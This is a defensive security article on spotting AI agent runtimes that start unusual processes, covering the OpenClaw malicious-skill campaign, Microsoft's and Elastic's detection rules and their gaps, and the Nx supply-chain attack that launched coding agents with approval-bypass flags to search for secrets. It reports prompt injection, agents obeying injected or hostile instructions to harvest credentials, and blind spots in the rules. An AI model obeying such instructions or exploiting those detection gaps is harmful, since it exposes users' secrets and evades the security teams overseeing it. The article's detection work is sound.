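# Detecting unusual child processes started by AI agent runtimes on endpoints

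## How an agent starts programs and what the endpoint records

An AI agent combines a language model with tools that act on a computer. The agent runtime is the program that connects them. It runs on a laptop or server, passes the user's request to the model, carries out the actions the model selects and sends back the results. Examples include Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Gemini CLI (Google), the code editor Cursor and OpenClaw, which people host on their own machines. Agent runtimes do much of their work by starting other programs, such as shells (programs that run text commands), package installers, compilers and network tools.

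Companies monitor the machines where agents run with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records process, file and network events and can raise an alert or block a program. Its sensor sends these records for analysis as a stream called telemetry. EDR rules have long treated some patterns in telemetry as suspicious, such as a shell started by a program that seldom starts one, a download tool fetching a script, or a process opening a file of passwords. Agents produce these patterns both in ordinary work and when an attacker is steering them.

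Microsoft's security guidance on OpenClaw uses the terms "expected automation" and "opportunistic execution". Expected automation means the programs an agent starts as a normal part of the task its user gave it. Opportunistic execution means the programs it starts because hostile text, a malicious add-on or an attacker took advantage of its access. The two can be hard to tell apart because both can consist of the same commands.

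### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer opens Gemini CLI in a project folder and asks it to fix a failing test. The runtime sends the request to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text and cannot start a program itself. That text can include a tool call, a structured block that names a tool and its arguments. Here the argument is a shell command that installs the project's missing packages and then runs the tests. Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes a loop for Claude in which the application runs the command in a shell it owns and returns the output, and the model replies with another command or a final answer. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement across Cursor, Gemini CLI and Claude Code: a model, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop around both.

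Up to this point the endpoint has recorded little beyond an encrypted connection to the model's provider. The useful process records begin when the runtime starts a shell. On macOS and Linux, according to Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, Gemini CLI hands the command to `bash -c`. Bash starts npm, the usual package installer for JavaScript. One of the packages has an install script, npm runs that script through a shell of its own, and the script opens a connection to fetch a component. In simplified form:

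```
zsh                                        the developer's terminal
└─ node /usr/local/bin/gemini              agent runtime
   └─ bash -c "npm install && npm test"    shell for the tool call
      └─ node /usr/local/bin/npm install   package installer
         └─ sh -c "node setup.js"          shell for the install script
            └─ node setup.js               install script
               └─ outbound connection, port 443
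```

A program that starts another is the parent process, and the program it starts is its child process. The process tree is the full record of which program started which. A process's ancestry is its chain of parents, grandparents and so on, up to the top of the tree.

### What the sensor records

For three of the events in the tree, the main fields would look roughly like this.

| Field | Installer starts | Install script starts | Script connects |
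|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:14:07 | 10:14:11 | 10:14:12 |
| Program and path | /usr/local/bin/node | /usr/local/bin/node | /usr/local/bin/node |
| Signature | Node.js publisher | Node.js publisher | Node.js publisher |
| Command line | node …/npm install | node setup.js | node setup.js |
| Parent | bash | sh | sh |
| User | dana | dana | dana |
| Destination | none | none | remote address, port 443 |

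The program, path, signature and user are identical in all three columns, so any differences between the events are in the command line, the parent and the destination.

Real sensors rarely provide the whole table in one record. Microsoft's *DeviceProcessEvents*, the reference for Defender's process table, lists dozens of columns for the new process and its parent but only three for the grandparent: name, process ID and start time. The row for `setup.js` would therefore include `sh` and npm's `node` but stop two levels short of Gemini CLI. To reach the agent, an analyst has to join that row to earlier rows, one generation at a time. Process IDs alone are unreliable for this because Windows reuses them. Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, avoids this problem by giving every process a unique identifier. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* describes it as an optional feature of Windows 11 and Windows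 Server 2025, so companies on those versions no longer need to download it separately.

The Defender user rstanile (2026) pointed out in *Why there is no Signature status for the new process* that the process table gives the signature status of the parent but not of the child. The child's status matters because a signed program starting an unsigned one is a very different event from it starting another signed one. Replies in the thread suggested looking up the child's file hash in a separate certificate table. They also warned that the query language's default join silently drops every file without a certificate record, and those are the files an investigator most wants to see.

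Network connections may not be recorded at all. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* explains that Sysmon leaves its network-connection event off by default because of the volume, though a separate event covers domain-name lookups. It also cautions that Sysmon's events are observations, that no single event indicates an attack, and that rare events aren't necessarily malicious or common ones safe. Process records also show what an agent did but not why. Zheng and colleagues argue that a system-level monitor can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one, so some newer sensors also capture the agent's prompts.

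### Why the direct parent is often not the agent

In the example tree, Gemini CLI, npm and the install script all have the process name `node`. Node.js executes these JavaScript programs, so the operating system lists Node.js, and the script's name appears only in the command line. A rule for "node starts a shell" matches both the agent's shell and npm's shell, as well as plenty of software on a developer's laptop that is unrelated to AI.

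Process names also change over time. Codex began as a Node.js program too, but its team later announced a move to Rust, as heise online's *Security and performance* reported. Vaughan (2026) notes in *The codex-rs Architecture* that npm installations still include a TypeScript wrapper, so a Node.js process can appear above the Rust engine in the process tree. Claude Code now comes as an executable with a JavaScript engine inside. Willison (2026) searched the installed `claude` file for readable text and found the version string of Bun, an alternative to Node.js. A detection rule that expects `node` as the parent will miss this version of Claude Code.

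An agent runtime usually runs commands through a shell, and sometimes through another launcher as well. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses `sandbox-exec` on macOS and `bwrap` on Linux to restrict what a command can reach. Claude Code starts a shell that loads the user's startup file, which may start programs unrelated to the request. Gemini CLI labels its commands by setting the environment variable `GEMINI_CLI=1` in each subprocess. This label is of limited use to an analyst because Defender's process table has no dedicated column for environment variables, and an attacker could set or remove the variable.

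A detection that checks only the direct parent therefore produces both false positives and false negatives. Detection has to follow the process ancestry and recognise the runtime from its command line or path as well as its file name.

### Routes to opportunistic execution

Prompt injection is the attack route specific to language models. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a README file, a web page or a chat message, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the model receives the user's request and the outside content as a single stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them.

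In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding-rule files, which developers download to tell an assistant how a project's code should look. The researchers planted instructions in such a file, gave Cursor or GitHub Copilot a normal task in one of five real codebases, and recorded the commands that ran. Across 314 payloads, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The tested versions date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to the odds today. The assistants' actions on the machine are more useful for detection. They searched the disk for Amazon cloud credentials and SSH keys (the files that log a user in to remote servers), created user accounts and installed scheduled jobs. Scheduled jobs are a form of persistence, a change that makes a program start again after logout or reboot. One assistant, told to find cloud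 credentials, scanned the entire disk, found that slow, and narrowed the search to the home directory, a sequence few coding tasks would produce.

Another route is an add-on that the user or the agent installs. A skill is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, and Microsoft regards installing one as equivalent to installing privileged code. Liu and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk, which found critical security issues in 13.4% of them. That category may well include flaws that aren't deliberately malicious, so the figure is better read as a measure of poor quality control than as a count of attacks. Among the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware, so these two routes are hard to separate in practice. An ordinary software package can run code without influencing the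 model, because its install script runs when the installer runs. The process tree above `setup.js` in the example would look the same whether the script was benign or malicious.

An attacker who already has code running on the machine can also launch an installed agent runtime and supply the prompt in the user's place. The evidence is then above the agent in the process tree, where an install script or an unfamiliar program appears instead of a terminal or an editor. This is only a lead, because scripts can also start agents legitimately. Codex, for example, provides the `codex exec` command for scripts that run it with no person present.

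Whichever route the attacker takes, the resulting processes normally run under the developer's own account. A child process inherits its parent's user identity unless something changes it, so the shell, the installer and the script can read any file the developer can read and use any login saved in those files. The operating system's access checks pass because the account has those rights. A sandbox limits what these processes can do. By default, Codex's sandbox blocks network access and allows writes only in the project folder. Microsoft goes further for OpenClaw and recommends a dedicated virtual machine with credentials used only by the agent. That would limit the damage and also let the user field distinguish the agent's activity from the developer's, since the agent would have its own account.

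### Approval, and the flags that remove it

Runtimes can require a person to approve a tool call before the command runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A permission-bypass flag, set at launch, removes this step. Claude Code's flag is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Codex's is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, and it also removes the sandbox. OpenAI's *Command line options* advises using it only in an "externally hardened environment". Anthropic gives similar advice and states that bypass mode offers no protection against prompt injection.

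People use these flags for everyday work anyway. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers skip the checks, and says that constant approval requests make it impossible to start a large task and walk away.

The flag is easy to search for because it appears in the runtime's command line. A user can also select the same mode in a settings file, so the flag's absence does not show that the mode is off. Missing human approval no longer stands out either, because recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews commands in the user's place. The flag is therefore best treated as a sign of exposure. Injected instructions would meet little resistance on a machine where it appears, but most such machines are presumably not under attack.

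### Process, credential and network signals

Long before agents existed, attackers were using programs that ship with the operating system, known as living-off-the-land tools. Windows includes `certutil` for managing certificates, but it can also download files, so an intruder doesn't need to bring a downloader that antivirus software might recognise. PowerShell, bash and curl can be misused in similar ways. The file is genuine and any signature on it is valid, so identifying the program doesn't show whether its use is malicious. Agents use many of the same tools, so the analyst has to rely on three groups of signals. These are close to the ones in Microsoft's triage rule for OpenClaw, which prioritises child processes that access credentials, install packages or contact unusual destinations.

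**Process signals** show which program ran, with what arguments and under which ancestor processes. On Windows, Claude Code starts PowerShell with `-ExecutionPolicy Bypass`, which looks alarming because malware also uses it, but is harmless here. According to Anthropic's tool documentation, script files would otherwise fail on a default Windows installation. The setting applies only to that process and does not override a company's Group Policy. A shell that downloads a script and passes it directly to an interpreter, as in `curl | bash`, is more worrying. Claude Code's auto mode blocks this by default, although quite a few legitimate developer tools are installed this way.

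**Credential signals** concern access to credential stores, the places where the machine keeps passwords, keys or tokens: browser data, the macOS keychain, Windows Credential Manager, and SSH and cloud key files. A test that reads the project's `.env` file and sends the key to the service it belongs to is normal, and Anthropic lists this among the actions that auto mode allows. Searching the home directory for SSH keys and cloud credentials, as Liu and colleagues observed, is abnormal. These signals are the hardest to observe. Sysmon has events for creating and deleting files but not for reading them, so the command line may be the only trace. But Claude Code can also read files with a built-in tool that does not need a shell command.

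**Network signals** concern which process makes a connection and where it connects. An installer that fetches a project's declared packages from the usual public registry is expected automation. A reverse tunnel, an outbound connection that lets outsiders reach a service on the machine without anyone opening a firewall port, is much harder to explain as part of a coding task. Many cases fall in between. Splunk's *Data Source*, a catalogue page from the security-monitoring company, classes a detection for network traffic during a Python package build as an anomaly, but puts several other package-installation detections in a category for known attacker techniques. The more cautious label seems right, because the connection at the bottom of the example tree is the JavaScript equivalent, and it could be the first record of a script that downloads a component or of one that uploads the developer's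 keys.

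## Microsoft's hunting queries for OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent runtime that people use as a personal assistant. It can run shell commands, edit files, control a browser and send email. The project was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot after a trademark request, so detection rules search for all three names. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) reported that it had more than 150,000 GitHub stars by 4 February and that users often give it broad access to their terminal and files. By default, the agent runs commands without asking for approval and its sandbox is off, according to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*.

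An OpenClaw skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions for the agent (SKILL.md) and sometimes scripts. Most users get skills from ClawHub, a public registry. In early February 2026, several security companies reported that attackers were using ClawHub to spread malware.

### What malicious skills started and what they sought

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign it called ClawHavoc. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count had reached 824, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports malicious characteristics in hundreds of a similar set of 3,016 skills, although some of the skills flagged were only badly written. One publisher accounted for 314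 skills, all of them malicious.

Many of these skills contained almost no code. Their instructions told the reader to install a helper program first. Windows users were given a password-protected archive, which scanners cannot open, and macOS users were given a command to paste into Terminal. Koi found that this command used `base64` to decode a hidden command and passed it to bash, which used curl to fetch a script from a bare IP address over unencrypted HTTP. The script downloaded a program with curl, used `xattr` to remove the marks macOS puts on downloaded files, made the program executable with `chmod`, and ran it.

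The program was a variant of Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent out by the month. Trend Micro analysed two samples that came with OpenClaw skills. The samples showed a fake dialogue box asking for the user's password, then collected the macOS keychain, data saved in 19 browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, Apple Notes and documents from common folders, and uploaded everything with curl. Koi also lists SSH keys and shell history. Trend Micro noted that its variant did not collect `.env` files, where developers keep keys, but Trellix's *When Agents Go Rogue* names them as a target.

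The process tree available for detection depends on who ran the command. In the main campaign, the user pasted it into Terminal, so the whole chain ran under Terminal, without OpenClaw as an ancestor. Trend Micro described 39 skills with which OpenClaw could fetch and run the installer itself, depending on the model behind it. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped, while GPT-4o either installed the program silently or repeatedly prompted the user to install it. Both models are old now, but the same skill could leave a process tree under OpenClaw, one under Terminal, or none at all.

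A few skills worked differently. Koi found two that ran a real market search but, partway through their Python code, used curl to fetch a command that gave the attacker an interactive shell. Another posed as a weather tool and used JavaScript to read OpenClaw's `.env` file and post the contents to a public web address. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, also describes early "auto-updater" skills that added a scheduled job, so the attacker's connection survived after the skill was removed.

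ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May. One hid its payload in a file with 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files.

### Microsoft's scenario and the query for shells and download tools

Microsoft's guidance, published on 19 February, sets out a plausible attack in five steps. An attacker publishes a malicious skill, and a developer or the agent installs it. The skill then gains access to the agent's tokens and stored instructions. The attacker uses the tokens to act through ordinary APIs, and finally keeps control by changing configuration, for example by adding a scheduled task or a permanently approved tool. This attack is slower than ClawHavoc, which took what it could find and uploaded it. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part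 II)* (2026) had already reported skills that change how an agent behaves in later sessions. The last two steps may not start any unusual program, so a search of process records is most likely to detect the attack around installation or just after it.

The guidance includes several queries for Defender's stored telemetry. The most relevant one finds agent runtimes that start shells or file-download tools. It checks each process start from the past 30 days against two conditions.

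The parent's file name or command line must contain "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot". Checking the command line is necessary because OpenClaw, like Gemini CLI, usually appears as `node`. The child's file name must exactly match one of seven names: the Windows shells `cmd.exe`, `powershell.exe` and `pwsh.exe`, the shells `bash` and `sh`, and the download tools `curl` and `wget`.

Neither condition tests what the command does. Microsoft leaves that to the analyst, and its triage rule puts credential access, package installation and unusual destinations first. The query's output includes the child's command line, which may show a package installation or a web address. To find a credential file that a script opened, or an address that a downloaded program contacted, the analyst needs the file and network records, if the sensor kept them. The output also omits the parent's command line, so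 a typical row shows `node` as the parent without the text that made it match.

The three priorities differ in how strongly they suggest a compromise. Installing packages is routine for an agent that writes code, so on its own it is weak evidence of compromise. A connection to a bare IP address over unencrypted HTTP, as in ClawHavoc, is harder to explain as normal activity. A process that reads browser passwords and then contacts an unfamiliar server would justify isolating the machine even before anyone knows which skill was responsible.

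### Hunting for rare skills and new listening ports

Another of Microsoft's queries searches command lines for `clawhub install`, extracts the next word as the skill's name, and counts the devices and accounts that installed it. It lists the skills found on the fewest devices first. The analyst then checks the name against an approved list, reads the skill's folder, and looks for shells, downloads or connections that followed the installation.

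Sorting skills by rarity works fairly well against ClawHavoc, because the attackers published dozens of near-copies under names with random endings, such as `auto-updater-161ks`, and each would probably appear on one machine at most. But most rare skills in a company will be harmless ones that only one person wanted, and a popular malicious skill would appear near the bottom of the results. Trellix reports that attackers used botnets to inflate download counts and push their skills into the registry's top-rated section. The query also relies on the exact phrase `clawhub install`, so it misses skills that someone copies into the folder by hand. If an option comes before the skill's name, the query records the option as the name.

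The query for listening ports finds agent processes that have begun accepting network connections. Mikhalov notes in *Hunting OpenClaw* that OpenClaw's gateway, its long-running main process, listens on port 18789, so that result is normal. The local address still needs checking, because a gateway that accepts connections only from its own machine is much less exposed than one open to the network. If outsiders can reach it, Microsoft advises isolating the host and replacing the credentials the agent used. The published query sorts on a time column that the previous step removes, so an analyst has to change the last line before the query will run.

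This query checks the name and command line of the listening process itself. In a lab test, Trellix told OpenClaw to download Netcat, a small networking tool, and have it listen on port 9999. The query could miss this because the listening process is `nc.exe`, whose command line may not mention OpenClaw. It would also miss the backdoor in Koi's market-search skills, which connected outwards and opened no port.

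### Elastic's rule for the same behaviour

The security company Elastic first wrote its detection rule *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026) on 2 February, more than two weeks before Microsoft's guidance. The rule runs every five minutes and raises medium-severity alerts, whereas an analyst runs a hunting query by hand and expects to sort through the results.

| | Microsoft's query | Elastic's rule |
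|---|---|---|
| Parent's file name | any | `node` or `node.exe` |
| Text identifying OpenClaw | in the parent's name or command line | in the parent's command line |
| Shells | `sh`, `bash`, `cmd.exe`, `powershell.exe`, `pwsh.exe` | `sh`, `bash`, `bash.exe`, `zsh`, `cmd.exe`, `powershell.exe` |
| Download tools | `curl`, `wget` | `curl`, `curl.exe`, `certutil.exe` |
| Other programs | none | Python, `base64`, `chmod`, `xattr`, `osascript`, `rundll32.exe` |
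| Exclusions | none | five network-discovery commands |

Elastic's list of child processes closely follows the macOS attack and includes `base64`, `curl`, `xattr` and `chmod`. The rule cites VirusTotal's report from the same day.

Elastic's first version had no exclusions. By 10 March, Elastic had excluded two commands, `ip neigh show` and `arp -a -n -l`, both of which list other devices the machine has recorded on its local network. The current version excludes five, including one for Windows. Elastic gives no reason, but OpenClaw's documentation describes a gateway that announces itself on the local network, and such commands may well be part of its normal operation. The exclusion applies only when an argument exactly matches one of the five, so a longer command that begins with `arp` still raises an alert. An intruder who used the agent to map the network with one of the five exact commands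 would not raise an alert.

Even with five commands excluded, the rule carried the labels "Noise: High" and "Profile: Aggressive" by the update of 25 September. Elastic's *Prebuilt rule components* says the company calculates these labels from telemetry across all its customers and recalculates them from time to time. The noise label describes only how many alerts a rule typically produces, and Elastic publishes no figure for the share of this rule's alerts that turn out to be harmless. "Aggressive" marks rules that produce many alerts or score poorly when Elastic weighs detection value against cost. Elastic recommends these rules for teams that can absorb the volume or plan to tune them. The likely cause of the noise, according to Elastic's notes, is that a developer who uses OpenClaw legitimately will set off the rule whenever the agent runs a build script or calls curl.

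### One download through both rules

Suppose a user on Linux asks OpenClaw to download and unpack a data file. The agent starts bash, and bash starts curl:

```
node …/openclaw/index.js gateway                      OpenClaw
└─ bash -c "curl -o data.zip https://… && unzip …"    shell
   └─ curl -o data.zip https://…                      download
```

| Event | Parent | Child | Microsoft's query | Elastic's rule |
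|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw starts the shell | `node`, with "openclaw" in its command line | `bash` | match | match |
| The shell starts the download | `bash` | `curl` | no match | no match |

Both rules match the shell but miss the download, even though `curl` is on both lists, because each rule checks only a process's direct parent and curl's parent is bash. Little information is lost here, since the shell's command line contains the whole curl command, including the URL. If OpenClaw had instead run `bash setup.sh`, with the curl command inside the script, the matching record would show only the script's name. Linking the download to OpenClaw would then require a query over the full process ancestry.

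When OpenClaw runs the ClawHavoc command, only the first shell is also a direct child of Node.js. The `base64`, `xattr` and `chmod` processes start under shells, so they don't match the entries that make Elastic's list look tailored to this attack. Elastic's rule still raises an alert on the first shell, and an analyst who reads that shell's command line will find a suspicious long block of encoded text piped into bash.

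This pattern has exceptions. When bash has only one simple command to run, it may replace itself with that program instead of starting a child, and a sensor can then record curl as a direct child of Node.js. OpenClaw's documentation also describes a file of saved shell settings that bash and zsh load before each command. The file is in OpenClaw's folder, so its path may put "openclaw" into the shell's command line. Microsoft's query would then match the download too, but Elastic's would not, because it requires a parent process named `node`.

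### Gaps in the lists

On macOS and Linux, OpenClaw first starts the shell named in the user's `SHELL` setting, which on a current Mac is normally zsh. On Windows it tries PowerShell 7 (`pwsh.exe`) first and falls back to the older `powershell.exe`. A copy of OpenClaw's documentation from May gives the same order.

| Direct child of OpenClaw | Microsoft's query | Elastic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `bash` on Linux | match | match |
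| `zsh` on a Mac | no match | match |
| `powershell.exe` | match | match |
| `pwsh.exe` | match | no match |
| `curl.exe` on Windows | no match | match |
| `wget` | match | no match |
| `python3` | no match | match |
| npm, running as `node` | no match | no match |

The omission of zsh is the most serious gap in Microsoft's list. On a Mac with default settings, the query can miss the first shell of every command OpenClaw runs, and macOS was a main target of ClawHavoc. Elastic has a similar gap on Windows machines with PowerShell 7, which many developers install. Adding the missing shell's name would close each gap.

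Microsoft tells analysts to prioritise children that install packages, but its list includes neither npm nor pip, the usual installer for Python. Adding "npm" would help little, because npm runs as `node` on macOS and Linux. pip often runs as a Python process, so Elastic's Python entry should cover many cases where OpenClaw starts it directly. More often, OpenClaw starts a shell and the shell starts the installer, so neither rule would catch the installer even if its list named it. Searching the text of the shell's command line is a better way to find these installs.

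OpenClaw can also start a command without being its parent process. On Linux, it has an optional "durable" mode for background commands that must survive a restart. These commands run as services under systemd, the service manager on most Linux machines, so their parent process is systemd, and they don't meet either rule's parent condition.

The text search for "openclaw" also produces false matches. When someone installs OpenClaw with npm, the installer's command line contains the word, and any shell it starts for an install script satisfies both rules before the agent has run. On Windows, OpenClaw starts its gateway through a small script that launches `gateway.cmd`. The script's path probably includes OpenClaw's folder. If so, Microsoft's query will report a `cmd.exe` each time the gateway starts.

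The looseness sometimes helps, however, as with the market-search skill that hides a backdoor. OpenClaw starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python starts `sh` to run the attacker's download. If Python's command line includes the skill's full path inside OpenClaw's folder, Microsoft's query matches the `sh` process, three levels below the agent. Elastic's rule raises no alert for that process because it requires the parent to be Node.js, not Python. This requirement filters out a good deal of irrelevant activity but also misses cases like this one.

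### What a match on names can establish

A match shows that a process with "openclaw" in its name or command line started a program with a listed name, and gives the time and account. This helps show where OpenClaw runs. Microsoft advises running it only in isolation, so a match on an ordinary work laptop deserves a follow-up even if the command was harmless. A match is weak evidence of an attack, because OpenClaw does most of its work by starting shells.

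A match also doesn't show whether the user wanted the command. Trellix directly asked OpenClaw to copy the clipboard to a file, to download and run Netcat, and to create a Windows scheduled task, and it complied each time. In the recorded process trees, `node.exe` starts PowerShell, followed by the download or by `schtasks.exe`. Trellix argues that the trees would be identical if the instructions had come from hidden text in a web page. It tested only direct requests, on older versions of OpenClaw, but the reasoning is sound because the runtime passes the same command to the same shell either way. In its investigation notes, Elastic accordingly advises analysts to check the user's conversation history for signs of prompt injection, since the process record doesn't include that history.

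Some skills do harm without starting an unusual process. Unit 42 describes a financial-advice skill that made the agent download a list of products with curl before every answer and then recommend them through links that paid the skill's publisher. The process record shows a small, ordinary download, and only its destination stands out, because the domain was already known from earlier malicious campaigns.

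The absence of a match proves even less, because JavaScript can read a file and send it within a single process. The fake weather skill therefore didn't need `cat` to read the `.env` file or `curl` to send it. According to an Elastic rule description on detection.fyi, rules for Amazon cloud credentials that depend on the name of the command-line tool miss programs that use Amazon's software library instead, as most credential-stealing malware does.

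One improvement is to require a sequence of events. In *Hunting for malicious OpenClaw AI in the modern enterprise*, Sattler, Brook and Winchester describe two such searches by the security company Red Canary. One looks for a change in OpenClaw's skills folder followed within five minutes by a shell that OpenClaw starts. The other looks for OpenClaw reading a sensitive file, such as Amazon credentials, followed by an outside connection through curl or wget. They consider both precise enough to turn into standing detections, but give no alert counts. That seems doubtful for the first search, since anyone who installs a legitimate skill and tries it immediately will produce the same sequence. The second is more convincing because it combines two of Microsoft's three priorities. However, it needs a sensor that records file reads, and it would miss a skill that sends the data from its own code.

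## The Nx attack: a package install that launched AI agents

The OpenClaw rules look for programs started by an agent, but in the Nx attack of 26 and 27 August 2025, a package's install script started the agents. Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects, had 4.6 million weekly downloads from npm's public registry, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). An attacker published malicious versions whose install script stole developers' login tokens. The script also looked for three command-line agents, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started any it found with a permission-bypass flag and told them to search the disk for files that might hold secrets.

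### How the poisoned versions spread

The attacker first stole the Nx team's npm publishing token. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the team's account of the incident, traces the theft to an automated check on GitHub that inserted the title of each proposed code change into a shell command. A command placed in the title would therefore run with write access to the Nx repository. On 24 August the attacker used that access to start the team's release process with an altered script, which sent the token to an outside address. The team had removed the faulty check two days earlier, but a copy probably survived on an outdated branch, according to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

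| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:32 | The attacker publishes `nx` 21.5.0 |
| 22:39 | Version 20.9.0 follows |
| 23:54 | Versions 20.10.0 and 21.6.0 |
| 27 August, 00:16 to 00:17 | Versions 20.11.0 and 21.7.0 |
| 00:30 | A user reports the problem on GitHub |
| 00:37 | Versions 20.12.0 and 21.8.0 |
| 02:44 | npm removes the poisoned `nx` versions |
| 09:05 | GitHub starts hiding the repositories that hold stolen data |
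| 10:20 | npm removes the last affected packages |

The attacker also poisoned versions 20.9.0 and 21.5.0 of `@nx/devkit`, `@nx/js`, `@nx/node` and `@nx/workspace`, version 21.5.0 of `@nx/eslint`, and version 3.2.0 of `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud`.

Some victims had no project that used Nx but had installed Nx Console, the Nx team's extension for the VS Code editor. The extension ran `npx nx@latest --version` at start-up to check for the latest version. The npx command downloads a package before running it, so opening the editor during those four hours was enough to run the attacker's script.

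### What the install script did

The poisoned package's configuration told npm to run `node telemetry.js` after installation. On Windows the script exited at once. On macOS and Linux, its code would produce a process tree roughly like this:

```
node …/npm install                                   package installer
└─ node telemetry.js                                 install script
   ├─ gh auth token                                  prints the GitHub login token
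   ├─ npm whoami                                     checks for an npm login
   ├─ claude --dangerously-skip-permissions -p "…"   agent
   ├─ gemini --yolo -p "…"                           agent
   └─ q chat --trust-all-tools --no-interactive "…"  agent
```

Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, recorded the upper part of this tree by running version 21.7.0 on a GitHub build machine with a monitoring tool from the security company StepSecurity. In the recording, `npm install` starts the script, and the script starts `gh auth token`. The agent launches in the tree come from the published code instead.

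The script copied the environment variables, where developers often keep keys, and the contents of `.npmrc`, npm's settings file, which can hold a publishing token. The agents only had to list file paths in `/tmp/inventory.txt`, and the script then opened the listed files itself. An analyst who looked only at the agent's activity would have found a file search and one new text file. The script read the secrets within a `node` process and didn't need to start another child process to do so.

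The script encoded the stolen data three times in base64, which anyone can reverse. It used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account, with a name beginning `s1ngularity-repository`, and uploaded the data there. It also added a command to `.bashrc` and `.zshrc`, which shells load at start-up, that tried to shut the machine down whenever the user opened a terminal. This sabotage is puzzling, because attackers usually change these files to gain persistence, and the shutdowns drew the victim's attention to a theft that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer.

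### How often the agents helped the attacker

The secrets of over 1,700 victims became public, and the cloud security company Wiz collected the leaked data of more than a thousand of them. About half of that group had at least one of the three agents installed, and most of those had Claude Code, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. Roughly 15% of all victims had Gemini CLI and 5% had Amazon Q.

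The search often failed even when an agent was installed. Some agents had no credit or valid login, and some copies of Claude Code required the user to approve the bypass flag. Claude rejected the task in almost a quarter of its interactions. The attacker rewrote the prompt during the attack, and one new version presented the search as security testing, a framing that Wiz links to refusals. Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because Gemini CLI kept to its workspace folder by default. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

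The AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz's first report, *s1ngularity* (2025), reported hundreds of successful cases, which is consistent with the 250 cases of leaked files found in the later analysis. The more than 20,000 leaked files contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms. The whole attack exposed over 2,000 verified secrets, so the agents contributed perhaps one in twenty. The models date from August 2025, and current ones may refuse more often or search better.

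Most of the damage came from the GitHub tokens, which the script took without any AI. Almost 90% of them still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories. Attackers used them to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. An alert on the agent launches could have covered at most about half of the victims. An alert on `gh auth token` running beneath an npm install would have covered nearly all of them, because the script needed that token to upload anything.

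### The agent as a child process

A rule that checks an agent's child processes, such as Elastic's rule for OpenClaw, fails to detect this attack because any child processes were searching for files, which coding agents do routinely. The evidence was in the agent's parent process and launch flags.

Either can be legitimate on its own, but the combination is much harder to explain. There is little reason for a package to start an AI agent while npm is installing it, and even less for it to switch off approval. Build servers do run both installers and agents, but the installer normally finishes before the job starts the agent, so the agent isn't a descendant of the installer.

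The attacker passed the prompt as a command-line argument, so a sensor that stored full command lines also recorded the instructions. An analyst could read the request for an inventory of sensitive files in plain English.

The top of the process tree can be misleading, however. For victims of the Nx Console route, the tree began with VS Code, where many legitimate agent sessions also begin. An analyst who checked only the first and last processes would see an editor and Claude Code, both of which look normal, and would miss the installer and its script in between.

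### Why a routine install looks similar

When npm installs a package, it can run up to three scripts that the package's author supplies: `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`. It can do the same for every dependency, including ones the developer has never heard of. A package without a script can still start programs if it contains a `binding.gyp` file, because npm by default compiles the package's native code with node-gyp, according to npm's *scripts*. node-gyp can start Python, `make` and a compiler, and download files that the compiler needs. Other packages use a script to download a prebuilt program for the user's operating system. According to *npms defaults are bad* (2026), few packages need any of this, and most that do contain native code.

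Elastic's *Node.js Pre or Post-Install Script Execution* (2025) shows how broad a general detection for install scripts can be. The rule matches when a `node` process starts with an argument such as `install` or `ci` and then starts any child process within ten seconds, which a compile step can do as easily as malware. The rule could also have missed parts of the Nx attack, because a large project may take longer than ten seconds to download its packages before any script runs, and the command that Nx Console used contains none of the listed arguments.

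More specific evidence comes from what happens after the script starts.

| Event | Routine install | Nx script | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shells and other programs start | common | yes | process events |
| Connection during the install | package registry or download site | GitHub's API | network events |
| Process opens files with secrets | npm reads its own `.npmrc` | `.npmrc` and the files on the agent's list | file-read events, if the sensor has them |
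| Shell start-up files change | rare | `.bashrc` and `.zshrc` | file events |
| New public repository appears | no | yes | GitHub's audit log |

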